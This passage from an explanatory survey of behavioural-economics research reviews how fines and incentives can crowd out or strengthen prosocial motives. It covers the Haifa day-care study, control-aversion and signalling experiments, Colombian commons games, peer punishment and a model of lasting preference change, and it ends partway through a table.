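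Two details favour the rival explanation, that parents only learned how lenient the centre was. First, lateness rose over three or four weeks, as one would expect if parents were testing how the centre would react. Second, it did not fall when the fine ended. If parents had treated the fine as a price, their old restraint should have returned once the service was free again. To make the price explanation fit, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a social norm that people go on treating something as a commodity after it has lost its price. The rival explanation needs no such addition, since cancelling a fine gives parents no reason to expect anything worse. If the rival explanation is right, the most famous case of crowding out does not show crowding out, but Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not refute either interpretation.

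Gneezy and Rustichini found some support for the price reading in another of their experiments, in which students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered no payment for their answers. They could not have learned from the offer that a punishment they feared was mild, so it must have changed how they saw the task in some other way. But a reward for test answers is quite different from a penalty for inconveniencing a teacher.

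In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) designed an experiment to distinguish the explanation that people treat a fine as a price for breaking a contract from other explanations of its effects. Participants were paid in advance for a tedious task and could then break the contract, keep the money and leave their partner with extra work. Some faced no fine, some a low fine, and some a fine proportional to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three conditions because the fines made prosocial participants, who gave more weight to other people's outcomes, less reliable and selfish participants more reliable, and the two effects offset each other. These fines went to the partner. In a further condition the fine went to the experimenter, which made it harder to see as payment for a service, and it raised compliance among prosocial participants.

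This is the best evidence that some people treat a fine as a price. It also shows that averages can mislead, since a null result concealed two real effects. But the evidence is limited because a fine paid to the partner also compensates the partner. Someone who cared about their partner as much as before could reasonably feel freer to break the contract when the fine went to the partner, but not when it went to the experimenter. If so, the fine reduces the harm of breaking the contract without changing the motive.

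A French town later fined late parents and got the opposite result from Haifa. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, introduced fines in its 32 municipal after-school centres in January 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). Deschamps and Pénin credit three features of the scheme: parents helped to design it, the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and the charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion of the child as a last resort. The justification should help if parents would otherwise see the fine as a price, and the threat of exclusion should help if they would otherwise see the fine as the worst that can happen. But the town introduced everything at once and had no comparison group, so we can't tell which of these features mattered.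 Parents in Asnières were also already far more punctual than those in Haifa, with only about 0.6 percent of pick-ups late.

### Control aversion

People may also resist a penalty because it takes a decision away from them. This can happen even if they think ill of no one and don't see the penalty as a price they can pay to avoid a duty. The explanation comes from Deci's puzzle experiment and the psychology that grew out of it, which holds that people enjoy an activity partly because they chose it, and that a reward makes it feel like an order. Close supervision and arbitrary deadlines reduce enjoyment in much the same way, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on money.

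Warneken and Tomasello (2008) found that children under two, who are too young to reason about markets, eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but that helping fell by 40 percent among those who had received a toy for it. The toy probably didn't make the children think worse of the adult, since a toy is pleasant to receive. But children who had learned to expect a toy might have helped less because they were disappointed when none came.

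Anecdotes about adults are harder to interpret. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a fifteen-day limit and planned to dock the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days in the following year, up from 6,432. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes attribute this partly to anger at the new system. But firefighters may also have seen the limit as an allowance, and the department cancelled their holiday bonuses during the dispute.

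Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the question in an experiment. An agent had 120 points and could give any number to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum, which was 10 points in the central version, or leave the choice free. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and 10 if controlled, so a principal facing such an agent should impose the minimum. Most principals nevertheless left the agent free, and they did better on average, since agents gave about 23 points when left free and between 17 and 18 when controlled. The loss from control was larger with a minimum of 5 and nearly vanished with a minimum of 20, because a higher minimum forces agents to give more of what they would otherwise have withheld.

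The experiment also suggests that agents took the minimum as bad news about the principal's opinion of them, although the result is usually cited as proof that people dislike control as such. Agents gave more when the experimenter imposed the minimum than when the principal chose the same one, so they seem to have minded the principal's decision to restrict them. Many of the agents who reacted badly also said that they had felt distrusted. Houser and colleagues found no such difference for fines, where a random threat did as much damage as an intended one. Fines and minimums may work differently, because a weak fine gives a person something to calculate, whereas a minimum leaves little to calculate and mainly shows what the principal thinks of the agent.

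Later replications have weakened the finding. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the low and medium minimum versions four times with a total of 476 participants. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. This is still crowding out, but a weaker form than the original study reported.

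### The spoiled signal

Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) starts from the observation that people do good partly to be seen as good, by others or by themselves. An incentive makes their motive ambiguous.

Suppose that 20 people in a town care enough about their neighbours to volunteer without pay, and nobody else volunteers. Observers can then be sure that any volunteer is a caring person. Say this reputation is worth 10 to each volunteer when observers are certain, and proportionally less when they are not. The town now offers a payment of 3, and 20 more people join for the money. Only half of the volunteers are now there because they care, so the reputation is worth 5. Each original volunteer has gained 3 and lost 5, and the least committed of them may stop. A fine on people who refuse to volunteer would have a similar effect, because observers could no longer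 tell a caring person from one who was avoiding the fine.

*Addiction to Rewards* summarizes a related argument by Paul Seabright from 2002, which offers another explanation for why a small payment can work worse than none. Seabright argued that small payments make it harder to tell virtuous people from others, but do not make up for the lost chance to show virtue by acting for free.

In this explanation, unlike the others, the incentive weakens the motive to earn esteem and leaves people's concern for those they help unchanged. The damage should therefore be greatest where other people can see both the deed and the reward. Carpenter and Myers (2010), in *Why Volunteer?*, looked for this pattern among volunteer firefighters in Vermont, some of whom received small payments. They measured altruism in an experiment, measured concern for reputation separately, and combined both with records of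 how often the firefighters turned out. Firefighters who were more altruistic or more concerned with their image were more likely to volunteer. Payment increased turnout, but the increase was smaller for those who cared more about their image, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts.

The firefighters' case is unusual because it concerns real, often somewhat dangerous service, and because payment became less effective without becoming harmful. Something other than a weakened motive could also explain this result. Volunteers who care a great deal about their image may already answer nearly every call they can, leaving payment little to add. Fire departments also choose whether to pay, and those that do may differ from the others in ways that affect turnout.

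### How common the effect is

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes counted how many of their fifty studies fitted each explanation. They found that 49 percent fitted framing, which includes moral disengagement, 29 percent fitted information about whoever set the incentive, and 25 percent fitted self-determination, which they also call control aversion. Another 18 percent were consistent with learning, in which the incentive changes the motives people acquire, and 31 percent showed crowding in. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because a study could count under several headings, as did the 14 percent that fitted both framing and information. When an experiment could not distinguish the causes, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes listed it under the one they thought best explained the result, so the ranking partly reflects their judgement. They did not list the spoiled signal as a separate mechanism.

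The tally is a poor guide to how often real penalties will backfire, partly because the games leave players room to be generous. It also covers only published experiments, and a paper is less interesting when it finds that an incentive worked as expected. Psychologists had begun testing the effect decades earlier, and they disagreed about it even when they pooled much the same experiments.

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce people's interest in a task. They found a small loss only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments, in which tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn them. Praise increased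 that time. Cameron, Banko and Pierce answered in 2001 with 145 experiments and argued that rewards reduce interest only under particular conditions.

Much of this dispute was about which results to average together. Deci and his colleagues objected to pooling praise with money, and dull tasks with interesting ones, since money can hardly reduce an interest that people never had. Cameron and her colleagues thought teachers and employers were hearing a general warning against rewards when the evidence supported only a narrow one. The two sides roughly agreed on the narrow warning, that a tangible reward can reduce people's later interest in a task they already enjoy if they expect the reward and it depends little on how well they do the task. Neither side's data bear directly on fines or on helping others, because the experiments mostly involved puzzles, games and drawing, and measured behaviour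 after the reward had gone.

Later work outside the laboratory has found less damage. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2020) reviewed more than 100 tests and ran field experiments in which paying people for enjoyable tasks improved their performance while the pay lasted. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) collected field evidence on 19 kinds of reward, and 18 of them increased donations, although Titmuss had expected incentives to do harm there.

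The most direct test is Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues' *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Nature, 2023). An earlier trial in Sweden had offered randomly chosen people 200 kronor, about $24, for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and vaccination rose by about four percentage points. Schneider and colleagues then used national vaccination records and surveys to check whether the offer had made people less likely to accept later doses without payment, lowered their trust in the vaccine or its providers, or worsened their moral attitudes. They found no harm on any of these measures, and the study was large enough to rule out even small effects. In a companion study, telling Americans about their states' payment schemes did no harm either.

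This is stronger evidence than most laboratory games provide, because the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and observed what people later did. It should lower estimates of how often a modest payment from a public body damages motives. It is less informative about penalties, because offering money for a vaccine doesn't imply wrongdoing, and because people also get vaccinated to protect themselves, so much of their motive isn't social.

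Good field evidence on penalties is much scarcer, because few authorities will fine people at random for research. In Norway, fines intended to shorten hospital stays lengthened them. Parents' lateness rose under fines in Haifa and fell in Asnières. The two sets of fines differed in size, justification and what could happen to parents who ignored them.

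## How a penalty can strengthen a prosocial motive

A fine can strengthen people's prosocial motives by persuading them that an act is wrong or that others will have to do their share too. People may also accept a penalty more readily if they helped choose it or if nobody profits from it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found crowding in more often in games with more than three players, such as the public goods game. One likely reason is that in a larger group, a penalty aimed at one person also changes what everyone else can expect.

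### Fines that mark conduct as wrong

*Norms from outside and from inside* (Juan Camilo Cárdenas, 2004) reports the standard example, a game that 265 users of rural ecosystems in Colombia played in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every player privately took between one and eight tokens from a common pool. Every token a player took reduced the earnings of each of the other four by 20 points. Players earned about 758 points each if everyone took one token and 320 each if everyone took eight. But a selfish player would take eight whatever the others did.

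After ten rounds, the experimenter explained to some groups that everyone would do best if each player took one token, and introduced a fine. After each later round, he inspected one of the five players at random and privately fined that player for each token above one. The low fine was 50 points per token, or 10 on average given the one-in-five chance of inspection, which was enough to move a selfish player from eight tokens to six. The high fine of 175 points per token would have moved a selfish player to one.

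Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that the villagers took 44 percent less than a selfish player would when there was no fine, and 55 percent less under the low fine. They read this as a 25 percent increase in the strength of the villagers' social preferences, but a table in the same survey puts the increase at 29 percent. The mismatch probably comes from the average used for play without a fine. *Institutions influence preferences* (Rodríguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas, 2007) reports that 64 groups took 4.6 tokens on average without a fine. That is 42.5 percent below the eight a selfish player would take, and 55 is 29 percent more than 42.5. If the average had been 4.5, the shortfall would have been 44 percent and the increase about 25 percent.

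| Average tokens taken | No fine | Low fine | High fine | Fine proposed but voted down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish player (calculated) | 8 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Villagers (observed) | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Neither percentage is a good measure of crowding in. Without a fine, the villagers extracted 3.4 tokens less than the selfish level, and with the low fine they extracted 3.3 less. The percentage grew because the selfish level fell from eight tokens to six. If the effects of the fine and the villagers' motives had simply added up, the fine would have cut extraction by two tokens, from 4.6 to 2.6, and the observed figure was 2.7.

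The one-token minimum favours a crowding-in interpretation, because players who already took one token could not take less, and those who took two could cut only one. Without a fine, choices were spread almost evenly from one to eight, so this limit applied to about a quarter of them. With the limit included, separability predicts an average of about 3.0 tokens, and the villagers took slightly fewer. The low fine may have strengthened their motives a little, but much less than the 25 percent figure suggests.

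The groups that voted against the fine provide better evidence that the message mattered. They faced no penalty, yet their extraction fell sharply in the next round and averaged 3.7 over the rest of the game, although it gradually rose back toward its old level. The experimenter had told them which choice was best for the group, and that seems to have been enough to change their behavior for a while. Cárdenas (2009), in *Social Norms and Behavior in the Local Commons*, similarly concluded from sessions with about a thousand villagers and students that people can respond to a regulator's stated rule even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

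Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues fitted a model with three types of player to the results. Some players are selfish, some feel guilty whenever they exceed the stated norm, and some feel guilty only to the extent that others respect it. In their estimates, most selfish players became cooperative when the experimenter stated the norm, but fewer did if he also enforced it. They call the gain from stating the norm a prescriptive effect and the loss from enforcing it a guilt relief effect, since a player who may have to pay for a violation seems to feel less guilty about it. They judged that the gain was larger than the loss in Colombia. They suggest that parents at the Haifa day-care centres already knew they ought to be on time, so they learned nothing from the fine and it only relieved their guilt.

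Raising the fine from low to high cut extraction by only 0.4 tokens, whereas a selfish player would have cut it by five. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, like Cárdenas, conclude that the fine worked as a signal and hardly at all as an incentive. But most players were already taking close to one token under the low fine, so they had little left to cut, and anyone who experimented or made a mistake could only take too much.

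An earlier experiment in rural Colombia had the opposite result. Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local environmental control and institutional crowding-out*, found that a regulation that should have made everyone better off did not. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, recounts that players who faced the fine took less at first, then more and more until they behaved like selfish players. Groups that could talk to one another instead of facing a fine took slightly less than before. Boston Review reports Bowles's interpretation that the villagers came to see the fine as the price of breaking a social norm. Enforcement was weak, with a low chance of inspection, which may be why the fine lost its effect. But the payoffs also differed from those in the later game, so we cannot attribute the different results to enforcement alone.

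Vertova and Galbiati (2010) tested the separate effects of an obligation and a monetary incentive in a public goods game with 210 Italian students. Some students learned that they had an obligation to contribute at least a certain amount, though nothing forced them to. Some students, with or without the obligation, faced a chance of a penalty for giving less than the minimum and of a reward for giving more. The obligation raised contributions by itself, and adding a weak incentive raised them further. A stronger incentive did not increase contributions beyond that, and it had no effect without the obligation.

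These results fit the definition of complements well. If a strong incentive did nothing on its own, a weak one presumably did nothing either, so the extra contributions must have come from combining the incentive with the obligation. But Vertova and Galbiati allow for two explanations. The incentive may have made people take the obligation more seriously or led them to expect that others would comply. In the second case, the students' own sense of duty need not have changed.

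Outside the laboratory, the clearest example is a Swiss fine for not voting, which was so small that hardly anyone could have voted just to avoid paying it. When the authorities removed it, turnout fell significantly. Postal voting saved people effort worth far more than the fine, yet it did not raise turnout. Patricia Funk, who studied the change in 2007, interpreted the fine as a reminder of civic duty.

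Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also compare the Haifa fine with the tax on plastic shopping bags that Ireland introduced in 2002. Use of the bags fell by 94 percent within two weeks. The Haifa centres gave no reason for their fine, and parents were sometimes late through no fault of their own. In Ireland, a publicity campaign preceded the tax, and shoppers had to ask for a bag in front of other people. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the tax crowded in social preferences, which is possible. But reusable bags are cheap, and nobody knows how far use of plastic bags would have fallen if shoppers had cared only about the price. The campaign might also have worked without the tax.

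Publicity may also matter because an announced fine reminds everyone of the norm, whereas a private one mostly affects the offender's earnings. Xiao and Houser (2011) imposed weak penalties in a public goods game with 72 American students. In some groups only the person punished learned of the penalty, and in others everyone learned of it, but not who was punished. The penalties crowded out cooperation when they were private and promoted it when they were public. Private penalties do not always backfire, however, since the Colombian fines that held extraction down were also private.

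López and colleagues (2011) ran a game with 180 Colombian fishermen and found that privately reminding people of the harm they had done to the group did not change average contributions. Publicly revealing some players' contributions raised the average substantially. A fine raised contributions further, but its size made no difference. Shame may explain part of this, although people who expect exposure may also be protecting their standing with neighbours they will meet again.

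### Assurance that others will do their part

Many people are willing to cooperate as long as they are not the only ones. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a lone contributor earns far less than the free riders, so someone who dislikes being exploited may keep their tokens even if they would have liked to contribute.

Suppose a group of four includes one person who always contributes, one selfish person, and two cautious people who contribute only if they expect at least two others to do so. The cautious members both contribute if they trust each other, but if either has doubts, both hold back and only one person in the group contributes. If the group fines the selfish member heavily enough to make that person contribute, the cautious members can count on two other contributors, so they contribute as well. The fine can therefore add up to three contributors. It never threatened the cautious members,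 and they care about the group as much as before.

Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) tested this with students at Hokkaido University in Japan. They told some players in a public goods game that others would be punished for failing to cooperate, but that they themselves would not. These players had no new material reason to contribute, yet they contributed more. This is the clearest evidence for assurance because deterrence, which complicates the interpretation of most experiments with fines, cannot explain the increase.

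It does not entirely rule out that the penalty works partly as a message. A player who hears that others will be punished for free riding may infer both that free riding is wrong and that others will stop doing it, and either inference would raise contributions.

The Colombian game provides indirect support. In Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues' model, a conditional cooperator feels less guilt as others take more tokens, and may enjoy breaking the norm if others take enough. One violation, perhaps accidental, can then lead to a series of others. This is how they explain why cooperation rose and then slowly broke down in groups that rejected the fine. Cooperation lasted under both low and high fines. The researchers estimate that people who cooperate conditionally without a fine tend to cooperate unconditionally under one, probably because they no longer need to retaliate by ceasing to cooperate.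 These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about guilt, which the experiment did not measure.

Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues' explanation also suggests that stating a rule and enforcing it have different effects. Stating the rule raised cooperation at once but did not sustain it. The fine may have relieved some players' guilt, but it kept cooperation from declining, so a planner who looked only at the first few rounds would have undervalued it.

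### Who sets the penalty, and how

In a public goods game, the same fine can have different effects depending on whether peers, a monitor, or the experimenter imposes it. Punishment by peers is the most studied case. In one version of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the groups changed after every round, so a punisher paid to reduce someone's earnings and never benefited from that person's later behaviour. Low contributors gave more after being punished. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that these players felt shame because someone with nothing to gain had paid to express disapproval. They concede that there is no direct evidence for this, and a selfish player who expected further fines would also have given more.

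Experiments in which players can express disapproval without reducing anyone's earnings come closer to isolating the effect of shame. Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players give one another disapproval points that cost the recipient nothing. Contributions rose about as much as with monetary punishment. In a game with 602 Zimbabwean villagers, Abigail Barr (2001) had each player announce their contribution and let the others comment on it, often with light-hearted criticism, and contributions rose. Fear of losing earnings in the game cannot explain either result.

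Tyran and Feld (2006) tested whether the way a fine is adopted changes its effect. In their public goods game, 102 Swiss students faced no fine for contributing too little, a mild fine, or a severe one. The mild fine was too small to make contributing worthwhile for a selfish player. It had no significant effect on contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when the players adopted it in a referendum. This may be because only a fine the players had voted for conveyed their peers' disapproval of free riding.

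The comparison suffers from selection bias, as do many studies of voting, because groups that vote for a rule differ from groups that vote against it. Suppose half of all groups are public-spirited and would contribute 16 tokens per person under a mild fine, while the rest would contribute 8. If an experimenter imposes the fine on every group, the average contribution is 12 tokens. If groups vote and only the public-spirited ones adopt the fine, the average among groups with the fine is 16. Voting seems to have added 4 tokens, although it changed nobody's contribution.

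In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) designed an experiment to separate the effect of voting from selection. Players first played a two-person game in which each did better by not cooperating, whatever the other did. Groups then voted on whether to penalize a player who defected against a cooperator. A computer randomly decided whether to follow the vote, and if it ignored the vote, it randomly decided whether to apply the penalty. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way, some of whom had the penalty because their group chose it and some because the computer did. The penalty raised cooperation more when the group had chosen it. Part of this effect could be assurance, because players may have inferred from a majority vote that the others meant to cooperate, but that would still be an effect of voting rather than selection.

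Letting people choose their enforcer can have a similar effect. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, ran a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers in which a monitor could punish the others. Some groups elected their monitor, and others got one by lottery. Farmers responded more to the authority of an elected monitor. The researchers decided which groups held elections, so the difference can't be explained by more cooperative groups choosing to hold them. But voters may also have picked people who were better at the job, so legitimacy may not explain the whole effect.

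Erte Xiao (2013) found in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* that when people knew an enforcer could make money by punishing, they no longer took a punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and punishment influenced behaviour much less. Suspicion about the enforcer's motive is enough to cause this, even if the enforcer punishes fairly. The same suspicion could help explain the Haifa result, where the fines went to the centre's owner.

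A rule or an enforcer is legitimate when the people subject to it accept its authority as rightful. People in these experiments seem to have accepted a penalty either because they had chosen the rule or the enforcer, or because the enforcer had nothing to gain. Either reason can hold without the other, since voters can elect a monitor who keeps the fines, and a disinterested stranger can impose a rule that nobody voted for. None of the experiments measured acceptance independently of cooperation, so legitimacy is an explanation for the results that the researchers did not observe.

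Some evidence also suggests that voting is not important. In the Colombian game, some groups voted for the fine and the experimenter imposed it on others. Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues found no difference in extraction between these groups under either the low or the high fine. This is more surprising because selection alone should have led the groups that voted for the fine to extract less. But there were few groups, particularly with the high fine, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The experimenter also explained to every group why a fine would benefit them, so voting may have had little further effect.

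Danila Serra's (2008) bribery game, played by 180 British students, suggests that who does the monitoring matters even when there is no vote on the rules. Some players acted as public officials who could demand bribes from citizens. Auditing from above did not reduce the number of officials who demanded bribes, and those who did demanded larger ones. When citizens could report corrupt officials, fewer officials demanded bribes. Serra attributes much of this drop to the non-monetary burden of being reported by the people one has cheated.

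Arguing over rules and running institutions together, as members of worker cooperatives do, may make people more public-spirited as well as more willing to accept a given penalty. A critic in Boston Review complained that Bowles's later book, *The Moral Economy*, treats citizens as targets of wise policy and pays little attention to their part in making it. The laboratory votes are too brief to test whether participation has this effect, and people who join cooperatives may have been public-spirited already.

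### When punishment falls on cooperators

All of this assumes that punishment falls on free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) tested this by running the same public goods game with peer punishment among 1,120 students in 16 places around the world. In some places players punished low contributors almost exclusively, but in others they also punished people who had contributed more than the punisher, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. The motive may be revenge for earlier punishment, or resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

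Cooperation was generally higher when players could punish one another. But punishment costs both the punisher and the person punished, and in many of the 16 places these costs exceeded the gains from higher contributions, so players earned less on average than they did without punishment. Antisocial punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that formal law and informal sanctions are complements, and that peer punishment helps a group only if a shared norm leads people to feel ashamed rather than resentful when punished. The pattern is consistent with this conclusion, but it is a correlation across 16 places that differ in many other ways.

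Punishing cooperators also does harm beyond the lost earnings. Carpenter and colleagues (2009) found that high contributors gave less after being punished, while free riders gave more. The same fine can therefore strengthen or weaken the prosocial motive, depending on who is fined.

Even a punisher with nothing to gain does not always make people more generous. In a study of 15 societies, which included hunter-gatherers, African workers and American students, one player divided a sum of money with a passive recipient. In one version, a disinterested onlooker could pay to fine a player who gave too little. Onlookers fined 30 percent of the divisions, but players gave significantly more under the threat of a fine in only two of the 15 societies and significantly less in four. In Accra, Ghana, they gave 30 percent less.

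The threat also seemed to displace moral reasons. Without the onlooker, followers of Islam or Christianity gave 23 percent more than people with no world religion. With the onlooker, that difference shrank to about a fourteenth of its size, and the player's own economic needs mattered much more. Players might have reacted differently to an onlooker they had chosen or who had explained the norm, but the study did not test this.

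The meaning of a sanction also varies with culture. Iris Bohnet and colleagues (2010) gave investors in a trust game the option of reducing the earnings of anyone who betrayed them. Having this option made Saudi investors much more likely to trust their partners and American investors much less likely to do so. The option seems to have reassured the Saudis. The Americans may have felt that it made the exchange about threats rather than trust, but the experiment does not show why they reacted as they did.

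### The conditions in people, and how firm they are

The best-supported finding is that a penalty works better when the people subject to it have chosen it or the person enforcing it. Two experiments that assigned the procedure at random support this, using different games in very different populations. The Colombian result suggests that the effect varies, and that it may shrink when people already understand what the penalty is for.

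It is also fairly well established that people cooperate more when someone they have reason to listen to states a norm. There is weaker evidence that a fine then increases cooperation by more than its cost would predict. Vertova and Galbiati's experiment supports this claim, but the Colombian figures, which are usually cited for it, are close to what separability predicts. A penalty should add least where people already know the norm, as in Haifa, but this is an after-the-fact explanation of one result, and no experiment has tested it.

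Shinada and Yamagishi's experiment is well designed to test whether penalties work by assuring people that others will cooperate, and the decline in cooperation in the Colombian groups without a fine is consistent with its result. To provide that assurance, a penalty has to reach free riders often enough for others to rely on it. The evidence that enforcers should not profit from penalties is direct but comes mainly from Xiao's experiment, and the 15-society study shows that having disinterested enforcers does not by itself guarantee a good result.

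The evidence that people must share a norm against free riding comes from the widest range of countries, but it has the weakest design, because researchers cannot assign norms to countries at random. None of these experiments varied all of the conditions together, so it is unknown whether a clear message can make up for an imposed rule, or whether a vote can make up for an enforcer who keeps the fines.

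## Temporary and lasting changes in motive

A planner can withdraw a fine that backfires, but this undoes the damage only if people's old motives return. In Haifa, parents kept arriving late after the day-care centres cancelled the fine. Most of the experiments described so far measured behaviour only while the incentive was in force, so they cannot show whether motives recover once it is removed.

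Bowles and Polanía-Reyes explain the difference with their own eating habits. Both were living in Italy when they wrote the survey, and both ate much more pasta there than in their home countries, either because they were following local custom or because they had acquired a taste for it. If they returned to arepas and potatoes back in Bogotá or Santa Fe, the preference was state-dependent, meaning that it lasted only while they were in Italy. If they kept eating pasta, the preference was endogenous, meaning that living in Italy had changed what they liked.

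In the earlier subsidy model, a state-dependent effect changes how strongly the baseline motive λ0 acts while the subsidy is in place, but not λ0 itself. An endogenous effect changes λ0 or how the person reacts to incentives, so the person behaves differently even after the subsidy ends.

A change in behaviour that lasts after the trip home does not necessarily mean that tastes have changed. Someone who learned to cook pasta in Italy would also eat more of it in Bogotá, with the same tastes as before. People who have lived under a fine may likewise have learned something that still affects their behaviour after it is removed, such as how strict the authority is or how selfish their neighbours are.

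### How incentives could change what people learn

In 2011, Sung-Ha Hwang and Bowles modelled how incentives could permanently change preferences. In their model, prosocial people contribute to a public good at a cost to themselves, and selfish people contribute nothing. From time to time, each person looks at a sample of the others and may switch type. People tend to copy the type that earns more, which favours the selfish. They also tend to copy the type that seems more common, because people come to like what they meet often. Schools, families and religious organizations also turn some selfish people into prosocial ones.

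A subsidy for contributors narrows the earnings gap between them and non-contributors, which helps the prosocial type spread. But it can also make prosocial people look rarer than they are. Onlookers may think, as in Bénabou and Tirole's account, that a contributor did it for the money, which is convincing only if the subsidy covers the cost of contributing. Or they may take the existence of any subsidy, however small, as a sign that everybody looks after themselves once money is involved. Either way, people who copy the majority see fewer prosocial people to copy.

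The prosocial share of the population stops changing when

(p̃ − 1/2) α/(1 − α) = β(g − s) − γ/(2p)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | True share of prosocial people | Solved from the equation |
| p̃ | Share that people perceive | Equal to p without a subsidy |
| α | Weight people give to how common a type seems, as against earnings and upbringing | 0.5 |
| β | Weight of earnings relative to upbringing | 1 |
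| g | Cost of contributing | 0.3 |
| s | Subsidy to each contributor | 0 or 0.05 |
| γ | Fraction of selfish people whom upbringing makes prosocial in each period | 0.2 |

The left side is the advantage that prosocial people get from seeming common, which is negative when they seem to be a minority. The right side is their loss in earnings minus the recruits they gain through upbringing. When there is a subsidy, the perceived share of prosocial people is p̃ = p(1 + Λc + sΛm), where Λc is the proportional error caused by the mere presence of a subsidy and Λm is the further error for each unit of it. Both are zero or negative. They correspond to λc and λm in the earlier model, but they distort people's view of one another instead of weakening a motive directly.

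With the invented values in the table and no subsidy, the share of prosocial people settles at 0.155. At that share, they lose 0.345 by being rare and 0.3 by earning less, and upbringing offsets the combined loss of 0.645. The share returns to 0.155 after a small change in either direction.

A planner who pays contributors 0.05 and assumes separability expects the share to rise to 0.173. If the subsidy makes prosocial people look 10 percent rarer than they are (Λc = −0.1), the share rises only to 0.167. If they look 40 percent rarer (Λc = −0.4), it falls to 0.152, below its level without a subsidy. The subsidy leaves the share unchanged when Λc is about −0.32.

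These shifts are small partly because this population has few prosocial people for others to overlook. The same misperception does more damage where most people are prosocial. The equation also has a second, higher solution, a tipping point. Above it, prosocial people are so common that imitation raises their share until everyone is prosocial, and below it the share falls to the stable level.

| Subsidy | Prosocial people look rarer by | Stable share | Tipping point |
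|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.155 | 0.645 |
| 0.05 | 0 (separability) | 0.173 | 0.577 |
| 0.05 | 10 percent | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0.05 | 40 percent | 0.152 | None: the share always falls |

Without the subsidy, a community in which 65 percent of people are prosocial is just above the tipping point, and the rest eventually become prosocial too. If the planner introduces the subsidy and prosocial people look 10 percent rarer, the tipping point rises to 66.7 percent and the prosocial share starts falling toward 16.7 percent. A planner who looked only at the stable shares would think the subsidy had done some good.

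The tipping point also determines whether withdrawing the subsidy helps. A population that had settled at 0.152 returns to 0.155 after the subsidy ends, but slowly, because people switch type only occasionally. The community that began at 65 percent does not recover if the planner ends the subsidy after its share has fallen below 0.645, because the share then keeps falling.

A fine on people who do not contribute narrows the earnings gap just as a subsidy does, so a fine can replace s if onlookers discount contributions made under a fine as they do subsidized ones.

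The result depends on that discounting, and the case for it is weaker than the algebra suggests. In the example, the subsidy covers a sixth of the cost, so only prosocial people contribute, and an onlooker could tell how many people are prosocial by counting contributors. The model therefore works only if people assume that others become selfish whenever an incentive is present, even when the payoffs show otherwise. The framing experiments make this plausible, since some people do seem to start calculating when money is involved, and others may know it. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes concede that no experiment they found could test the mechanism.

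### What happens when the incentive goes

Experimenters can test whether an incentive has lasting effects by introducing it and then withdrawing it. Falkinger and colleagues did this in 2000 with 196 Swiss students, some of whom played a public goods game under a scheme that rewarded high contributors and penalized low ones. While the scheme was in place, these students contributed almost exactly what selfish players would under it. After it was withdrawn, they contributed 26 percent less than students who had never experienced it.

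In *Institutions, Motivations and Public Goods*, Reeson and Tisdell (2008) told 98 Australian students in a single sentence that everyone would earn more if everyone contributed. That alone raised contributions dramatically. They then imposed a minimum contribution for four rounds without warning, and contributions rose further. When they lifted it, contributions fell to 20 percent below their level before the minimum. In an earlier version, *Markets, Motivations and Public Goods* (2007), they also tested a competitive tender, in which people who had been acting on social preferences turned to maximizing profits. Reeson and Tisdell warned that such effects may be hard to reverse.

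The 20 percent figure compares students with their own earlier play. Contributions to public goods tend to fall with repetition anyway, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's sessions, so some of the drop may not have been caused by the minimum. The 26 percent figure is sounder because it compares students with others who had never faced the incentive.

The most thorough comparison of this kind is *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025). Bowles and Polanía-Reyes had included an early version in their count. In the experiment, 500 students at the University of St. Gallen played principals and agents. A principal offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, and the agent then chose an effort from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort was worth 35 to the principal and cost the agent 7, with the first unit free, so a selfish agent would choose 1 whatever the wage.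 In some phases, principals could add a fine for falling short or a bonus for delivering, and the largest of these could make a selfish agent choose 12. The table gives average effort in a later phase, when no principal could add a fine or bonus.

| | Had experienced fines or bonuses | Never had |
|---|---|---|
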